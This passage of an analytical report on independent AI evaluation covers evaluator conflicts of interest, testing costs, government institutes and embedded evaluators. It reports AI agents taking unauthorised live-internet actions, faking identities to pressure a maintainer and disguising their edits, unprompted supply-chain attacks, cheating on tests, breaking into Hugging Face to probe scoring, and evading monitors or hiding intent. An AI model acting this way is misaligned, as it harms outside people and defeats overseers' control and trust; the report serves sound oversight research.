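### Shares, repeat contracts and job offers

Evaluators may have a financial interest in a developer even if the developer pays them nothing. Many people qualified to test AI models used to work for AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. An evaluator who holds such shares could lose money by writing a report that delays a release. Assigning that person to test a different company's models doesn't fully solve the problem, because bad news about a rival might make the shares more valuable. It would be safer to keep such people from deciding a report's conclusions.

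Repeat contracts create a less obvious conflict. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer may not be able to afford to lose that developer's business. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. If AI evaluators had to publish the share of their income from each developer, readers could see where this pressure was greatest.

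Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose all their financial relationships. They also propose standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. California's ban ends with the audit. A longer ban would protect the public better, but it would also make evaluation a less attractive career when evaluators are already short of staff.

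Some personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has assessed nuclear safety and worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked directly on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

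METR has become stricter about donations. Barnes once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from AI company employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. This is an improvement, because an organisation that got 40% of its money from the staff of the companies it tested would have had trouble calling itself independent.

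### What an evaluation costs

The cost of an evaluation includes writing the tasks, measuring how well people do on them, running the model, paying specialists and keeping everything secure. Few evaluators publish their full costs, but some figures are available.

**Writing test tasks** mostly takes experts' time. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews (six for each of 138 problems) just to find faults in tasks that engineers had already screened.

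**Human baselines** can be fairly cheap if participants can work at a desk. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant to Epoch AI for a tournament in which mathematicians would attempt part of a difficult maths benchmark. The grant also covered tests to make sure the benchmark captured the models' full ability. Hong and colleagues' biology trial needed 153 people, a laboratory and eight weeks, so a baseline like that would probably cost much more.

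**Model runs** vary widely in price. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

**Specialist staff** are expensive because testing organizations compete with AI companies to hire them. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Insider reporting cited in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

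**Security** costs money and slows the work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only certain staff may see. Restricting access reduces the risk of leaks, but it leaves fewer colleagues able to check a sensitive result. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and they later probed its publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR (2026) investigated with its security consultants and concluded that the attackers had probably not reached any sensitive information.

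### The budget for 68 maths problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the cost of running a test in unusually complete detail. The benchmark contains 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether the proof is correct.

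One full run can therefore cost at most 68 × $300 = $20,400. Epoch AI ran five models, so the whole comparison could have cost up to $102,000. Only Astra solved any problems, one for $218 and another for $247. Its 66 failures cost up to $300 each, so its run cost at most $20,265.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts at the same problems, with larger budgets and different software around the model.

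| | Benchmark run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Problems solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Average cost per problem solved | About $10,000 | About $44,000 |

Most of the money went on failed attempts. The successful ones cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but nobody knew in advance which would succeed. The extra spending of roughly $200,000 yielded three more solved problems, at about $67,000 each.

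Every successful attempt at those three problems cost more than $300, so the cap probably kept these solutions out of the benchmark score. Epoch AI is right to treat 2 out of 68 as the official result, because the later attempts followed no fixed rules. But someone testing for a dangerous ability would care more about the result of 5 out of 68, which cost about eleven times as much. An evaluator with only $20,000 would have reported that the model was much less capable.

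These figures exclude staff costs, and Epoch AI got many of its tasks almost ready-made. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had been cataloguing Erdős's problems since 2023, and a Google project had already translated 50 of the 68 into Lean. Epoch AI had an AI model translate the other 18 and was still looking for experts to review them. Evaluators who want to test whether a model can help someone make a new biological weapon have no public catalogue to start from.

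The tasks also become less useful over time. By 29 October, about two months after the benchmark appeared, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI (2026). None of the models tested so far had training data recent enough to include the solutions, but future models will. Epoch AI can leave the solved problems out of later comparisons, but if a quarter of the set is solved every two months, it will soon need new ones.

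### Why testing the newest models gets more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues studied the cost of running AI models on three benchmarks, covering science, mathematics and programming, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year, while the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of about 3 to 18.

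Testing the best models costs more because they are larger and write much more before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a small improvement that takes 100 times as much computing. Even if computing becomes ten times cheaper, the new best score costs ten times as much as the old one.

Suppose a test of the best model costs $1,000 today. In two years, the same test of the best model at that time will cost $9,000 if costs triple every year, or $324,000 if they rise 18-fold every year. Such a wide range makes it hard for an evaluator to budget. The range is also based on very few models, because only five to seven had set a new record on each benchmark. On the programming benchmark, the average testing cost across all models stayed roughly flat, though some models cost thousands of dollars to test.

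Gundlach and colleagues worry about the cost of testing for small academic groups, especially those that need to test many models or use several benchmarks. Their data also excludes the newer tests of agents and long documents, which they consider too expensive for these groups. Private firms such as Artificial Analysis can afford to test many models, but they publish only some of what they learn. Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the cost of their tests along with the scores, which would have scientific value and also help funders see how much a useful test costs.

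As the price of reaching a given score falls, some kinds of testing become cheaper. If it costs $1,000 to show that a leading model has a certain ability, it may cost only $100 to $200 a year later to check whether a cheaper model has caught up. Computing costs are therefore a weak reason not to test models that are a year behind the leaders.

### The people who can do it

METR is probably the best-funded non-profit evaluator. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND for joint work on evaluations (RAND, 2024). About $17 million of that was for METR (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in further commitments from the previous six months.

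According to Business Standard, METR had about 35 employees and was struggling to hire researchers despite having raised plenty of money. Barnes said METR was short of talent, not funds. The figures support this, since paying all 35 the highest salary METR has advertised would come to about $17.6 million a year. METR did recruit several researchers and an experienced chief operating officer between March and June, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

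CNBC describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small groups in an industry with historic amounts of capital. Investors have begun to back commercial testers. Inc. Russia reported that Vals AI raised $40 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its revenue was eight times that of 2025, its staff had grown from 8 to 25 in less than a year, and it planned to hire another 10 to 15 people. Vals AI tests models on law, finance, software, biosecurity and hacking, and has started a programme for US federal agencies.

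These sums are tiny next to what developers spend. Koivula and Tlaie put the annual capital spending of the largest AI companies at $100 billion, more than 1,000 times METR's $71 million. METR doesn't need to match that, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but the developers can outbid it for almost anyone it wants to hire.

The scarcest people are those with two kinds of expertise. A good biologist may not know how to get the best out of an AI agent, and a good programmer may not notice that a laboratory protocol would fail. Evaluators can put the two on the same team, but someone still has to turn the biologist's concerns into a test and judge the result. Experienced hackers who understand AI agents are valuable for similar reasons, as are statisticians who can design a test that uses only a few expensive runs.

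Some of the work also requires a security clearance. Evaluators can usually test hacking on simulated networks without one, and biologists can compare a model's advice with published research. But only people with clearance can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons or hostile groups. A private evaluator without cleared staff may be able to establish that a model gives detailed answers about a weapon, but not whether those answers would help a secret programme.

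### What nobody gets round to testing

Evaluators concentrate on a few companies. Between March and early November 2026, METR lists company reviews, tests of internal monitoring systems and pre-release evaluations, eight in total. Six concerned Anthropic and two OpenAI. METR's risk report in May also covered Google and Meta. This focus is a sensible use of METR's 35 people, since these companies make some of the most capable models, but smaller developers get much less attention. Outside tests might find more at smaller developers, because their safety teams may be smaller.

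Anyone can download an open-weight model, but often nobody has a reason to pay for testing it. The developer may have no safety framework that requires testing, and the users who benefit are scattered around the world. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models made up much of the low and medium price range among the best-value models on the science benchmark in November 2025, so a criminal with little money might well choose one. The developer can't recall an open-weight model if someone finds a danger later, and people who download it can train it further, creating versions that nobody has tested.

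Testing in more languages adds work because each one requires a translation that keeps the difficulty the same and a fluent expert to check the answers. If a safety test costs $20,000 in English, it might cost $200,000 in ten languages. Repeating it every month as the model changes would cost $2.4 million a year.

Updates are easy to miss because the product often keeps the same name. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which its findings remain valid, and they want the findings to expire automatically when those conditions change. This would stop people from relying on outdated findings, but someone would still have to pay for new tests.

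### Setting priorities

AISI summarises advice published by the French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) for evaluators who can't test everything. INESIA recommends that evaluators first ask which decision the test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. They should then start with light tests, do deeper ones only if the first results suggest a problem, and state the limits of their work in the report.

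Suppose a developer updates a model every month, and its evaluators can afford two full biology tests a year. Under INESIA's approach, the evaluators could run a few hundred automatically graded questions after every update and save the full tests for updates that noticeably raise the score. If no result would lead the developer to change or withdraw the update, the evaluators should spend the money elsewhere.

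Light tests involve little elicitation, so they miss the abilities that are hardest to bring out. A model could pass every quick check and still be dangerous if someone spent a month working with it. Evaluators should therefore choose some updates for full testing at random, as Duflo and colleagues did with their repeat visits. Developers could not then predict which updates would get only light tests.

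Evaluators may also be tempted to save money by skipping quality checks. In February, the international network of government institutes recommended on AISI's website that evaluators keep some checks even when resources are limited, such as reading transcripts of what the model did. Without that check, METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete would have been about twice as high, because it would have included successes that came from cheating.

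### How much automation can help

Automation can already do much of the routine work of testing. METR has released Hawk, its software for running many evaluations at once, and says at least one government unit uses it. A small group using Hawk doesn't have to spend months building its own version. Automated tests also make it practical to check a model in many languages or after every update.

FrontierMath Erdős requires proofs written in Lean, which a computer can check with very little chance of error, so Epoch AI doesn't need to hire mathematicians to read every answer. But writing a proof in Lean is much more work for the model. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another of Erdős's problems with an 18-page proof in ordinary language, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code. A model could therefore solve a problem and still fail the test because the budget for the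 run was spent before it finished translating its proof.

Most safety tests have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. Software can check whether a model broke into a simulated network, but not whether its advice would help a novice grow a virus. If another AI model grades such advice, evaluators need to compare a sample of its grades with human ones and check that it doesn't favour models from its own developer, particularly if that developer supplies the grader for free.

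Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower some costs but not to remove them all. It saves the most time on tests that evaluators already know how to run and score. It will do less to ease the shortage of the kind of people METR is trying to hire, because someone still has to work out what a new model might do that existing tests would miss.

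## Testing by government institutes

Government institutes can fill two of the gaps that private evaluators leave. They can clear staff to read classified information about weapons, and taxpayers fund them, so they don't need developers' fees or donations. Britain and the United States both founded such institutes in November 2023. But developers decide whether to let them test unreleased models, and politicians can change what the institutes do with the results.

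### Two institutes with no power over developers

The American institute began under an executive order that President Biden signed and President Trump later revoked. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre remained within NIST, part of the Commerce Department.

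| | British institute (AISI) | American centre (formerly CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, since July 2026 | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, plus a temporary loan |
| Developers with agreements | Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
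| Own power to stop a release | None | None |

The British budget is an estimate from two comparisons. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the American budget at about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work that the government's AI Action Plan assigns to it, and Britain already spends about that much.

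Neither institute has the European Commission's legal powers over developers. According to Transformer, nobody in the US government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, and Congress hasn't written CAISI's duties into law. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but seems to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the UK prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security.

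Publicly funded institutes can still have ties to the industry. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at the American centre, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

### What developers agree to

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

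NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. Developers frequently supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

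McCann (2026) reported in *The New Standard* that all three companies had also agreed to British testing, but AISI lists only one new partnership that month, with Microsoft. Google DeepMind already had one from December 2025, and AISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under their broader agreements with the British government.

The two institutes mainly test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and try to break safeguards. AISI has also examined whether models would sabotage research on AI safety, and has tried to get past the monitors that AI companies use on their own agents. Both institutes also test open-weight models, for which private evaluators often have no client. In July 2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had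 been six to ten months.

The developer hears about problems and decides whether to fix them. Other government agencies may see the American results, while the public sees only what the government or the developer publishes. Transformer looked at the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI and none to CAISI. CAISI may still have found some. Part of its work can be classified and developers choose what to include in their reports, so outsiders can't tell whether its tests are finding anything.

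### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Kimi K3

The two institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release. They had tested it before release on biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, and compared it with earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In most of the American tests, publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards. A joint report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

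Their 2026 evaluation of Kimi K3 better illustrates what the institutes can do without an agreement with the developer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in time to inform people about the model before they could download it.

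The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to two of their hacking tests. They ran ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and The Last Ones, the simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's own code | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
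| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete captures of the network | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests. Kimi K3's stayed on, but they didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably don't explain the difference in scores.

The single complete capture shows that a model anyone could soon download can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. It does little to establish how often this would happen, because one success in ten runs gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 40% for the success rate. NIST also acknowledges that the network had no active defenders and that its designers had deliberately included a route for the attack.

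This was good testing. The claims were narrow, and the report gave the computing budget and came out while the information was still useful. But neither institute could have stopped Moonshot from releasing the weights, whatever the results.

### When a test reached real people

A few days later, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them, in 122 runs in total. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

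In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real harm, but noted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

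The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour, but it had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would do the same elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and messages on GitHub that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it doesn't know to what extent they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

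Customers can't buy the models in the configuration that AISI tested. The incident is therefore strong evidence that such behaviour is possible but very weak evidence about how often deployed models behave this way. It also shows that evaluators can themselves endanger the public. AISI said it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

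AISI has promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and better checks that its tasks are solvable. It also plans to have METR review the incident. METR has the right expertise, but it receives support from AISI, so it isn't an ideal judge of AISI's conduct.

In September AISI studied the same kind of behaviour in a full simulation, where agents couldn't reach anyone real. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that in 29.2% of runs Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software the victim relies on, against targets outside its task. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Nobody had asked either model to carry out these attacks.

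The public version of Astra has filters that the tested version lacked, and a different scenario could have produced a very different rate. The ranking is more interesting than the percentages because it is the opposite of what OpenAI found in its own tests with tempting targets, where only GPT-5.6 Sol attacked.

Both results could be correct, since the scenarios differed. On 9 September, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how its test with tempting targets related to the model's training. It also added that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A customer who had read only OpenAI's results would have thought Astra much less likely than its predecessor to attack without being asked. AISI's results are a good argument for a second tester who designs different tests, but they came out 25 days after OpenAI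 began releasing the model.

### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to AISI. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By the end of 2025 it had dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done.

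Members have run joint exercises to find out whether different laboratories get the same result from the same test. In the first, in 2024, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the scores. For example, one laboratory may let the model write longer answers than another, or rent it from a company that has compressed it to save money. Both laboratories would report testing Llama 3.1, but their scores might differ for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

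A later exercise, which AISI described in July 2025, covered agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. Singapore's part used nine languages to test how safely models behaved as agents and how well other models could judge that behaviour. If the judging model is weaker in one language, an agent may appear less safe in that language even if it behaves the same.

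The participants were more interested in problems of method than in the scores, because testing agents was so new. It still has no standard process. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake made along the way, so evaluators have to read every step.

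These exercises are the closest thing AI testing has to the proficiency tests that accredited laboratories take, though they have no known right answer. They show that a government should check that the test settings match before it compares its own score with another institute's or bases a legal limit on one. The Network's guide to best practice may help, but its members don't have to follow it.

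### Scale AI and blind data

The American institute has also tried to share the work of testing. In February 2025 it chose Scale AI as its first outside evaluator. The two planned to design tests together, which Scale would then run for developers. That June, Lutnick reorganised the institute, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale. NIST lists no evaluations by Scale among the centre's recent work, so the arrangement seems to have produced little. Meta's stake would have given Scale an obvious conflict of interest in testing models from Meta or its rivals, so any similar agreement ought to end automatically if a developer buys a large stake in the evaluator.

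NIST launched a more open scheme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), on 27 July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that developers submit models voluntarily and NIST tests them on data the developers never see. Researchers can contribute datasets and tasks, and in return NIST tells them how leading models perform. NIST planned to start with a small number of outside models and expand in four phases.

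The blind data in NIST's programme should prevent the contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, but the programme isn't a safety test yet. It starts with models that interpret images and text in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST warns that early results may not predict how models perform in other uses, and that publishing a result doesn't mean the government endorses the product.

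The same arrangement would suit tests of dangerous abilities, where evaluators already have good reasons to keep the questions secret. But NIST would need a way to make developers take part, because a company that expects a bad score can choose not to submit its model.

### What happens after a bad result

A government can sometimes block a model even when its testers cannot. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model involved only days before Anthropic took it offline, but that the tests had little influence on the decision. Senior officials, business leaders and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued over the decision. CAISI also played little part when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

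The government was therefore willing to intervene, but it had no rule for what evidence would lead it to do so. A developer in that position can't know which test results would get its model approved, and it may do better to lobby the White House than to fix the problems the testers found.

British testing more visibly leads to fixes, but only because developers cooperate. They have reasons to, since AISI charges nothing and finds faults that could embarrass them later. Those reasons are weakest when fixing a fault would be expensive or delay an important release, which is when outside pressure matters most.

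The American centre has also become less independent of politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to Transformer, people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

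In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer, and Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Yet NIST lists assessments of Kimi K3 in July and of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August, so the ban doesn't seem to cover everything. Publishing only assessments of Chinese models informs the public poorly, because Americans mostly use American models, and makes the assessments less credible, because readers can't tell whether the centre would be as frank about an American company.

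Since September the centre has moved closer to the White House. It took its current name, CAISSI for short, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the force has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI.

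Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. It may get more money, but that won't help the public much if the results stay secret. The centre also has an awkward mix of official duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating American models for dangers alongside resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation and helping to ensure that the United States dominates international standards. An accreditation body would probably question the impartiality of a private laboratory that promoted the products it tested.

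The AI Security and Innovation Act, backed by some members of Congress, would write the centre's duties into law, raise its authorised funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer also describes the draft Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors.

A law would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it keep good staff. It wouldn't by itself stop a president from dismissing a director or holding back a report. Congress could also require the centre to publish at least a summary of every evaluation, with dangerous details removed, within a fixed time and whichever country the model comes from. This requirement would be much easier to draft than a power to block releases, which would need agreed thresholds and tests good enough to defend in court. It would also give developers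 a stronger reason to fix what the testers find, because their customers would eventually read about it.

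## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

Government institutes mostly test the models that developers send them. An embedded evaluator works on a developer's premises or in its internal systems, and can also examine how staff train a model, how they use it and what they do when it misbehaves. In 2023, METR tested unreleased models but had no right to publish its findings. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to accept embedded evaluators, and Anthropic had promised not to veto METR's findings.

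### Tests under confidentiality agreements

The earliest work with AI companies that METR lists is its testing of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, dated March 2023. METR was then part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Some people later mistook METR for an auditor, and METR publicly corrected them, describing the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight. The tests took place under confidentiality agreements, so METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release.

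METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI supplied several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI didn't let METR fine-tune the model either. A reader who believed METR had audited GPT-4 might have taken its silence to mean it had found no problems, but METR was not free to report any.

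Short deadlines were another problem. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more elicitation would have raised the scores, and wrote that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough on its own to manage the risk. OpenAI rejected suggestions that it was compromising on safety.

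Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why more time with the finished model would not have solved every problem. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo now works as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the break-in at Hugging Face supports it. The agents responsible were taking an internal test at OpenAI, and Apollo points out that a test of the final model could not have caught a problem that arose so much earlier.

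### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model quietly weakening safety research or poisoning the training data of future models.

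For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed the company's autonomy threshold. Anthropic staff also answered questions in writing and in interviews. METR began the review on 20 August and published it on 28 October.

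METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for what it wrote in its reasoning. A model penalised for writing down a bad intention may learn to leave it out, which would hide the intention from people who monitor its reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would have had no easy way to discover the mistake if Anthropic had not looked again.

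To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. A single interview is a weak check. If one employee in five knew that an answer was wrong, interviewing one employee at random would have a 20% chance of reaching someone who knew, while interviewing ten would have about an 89% chance.

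Anthropic removed details from the public version about how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how its internal research was going. METR compared the public version with the unredacted one, found the redactions reasonable, and confirmed that each is marked. Readers could not have checked this themselves. METR also had to submit its review to Anthropic before publishing it, and Anthropic changed nothing.

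METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue harmful aims "instinctively", without writing any reasoning about them, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this. METR thought such behavior was unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. An earlier draft of the review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic dealt with many of them, so the final version has 3 significant and 9 minor issues. METR could not directly verify some of the company's figures, including its estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. The review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's argument follows from the material it supplied, but weaker evidence that the material was complete and correct.

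### A less favourable review

METR's *Updates* lists four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and November 2026. The May review shows that METR is willing to reject an argument. It covered the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, which deals with the danger of AI speeding up or taking over AI development. Anthropic again gave METR non-public material.

This time, METR (2026) did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and the wording and lack of detail in the questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, describes a METR trial that shows how far off people can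 be. AI tools were expected to save software developers time, but the developers took longer to finish their tasks with them.

Five months after this review, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, so an unfavourable verdict need not end an evaluator's relationship with a developer. This is only one case, though, and a verdict that threatened to stop an important release would be a harder test.

### Four companies in one report

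For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's full reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI and how fast the company was progressing. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could use in the public report, which it wrote afterward.

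METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones. It did not need the companies' approval for this conclusion, though they received a draft a week before publication and could comment on it. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which required METR to submit its reports for approval.

The other terms were much weaker. Any company could leave the project silently any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew because it disliked the findings. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

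METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the project. This was part of the reason it offered the silent exit, and it was also slow to object to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR deserves credit for admitting this, and the admission is good evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure even from companies that don't pay it. METR expected rogue deployments to become more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

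### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that METR investigated together with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. According to METR's report, published on 26 August, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

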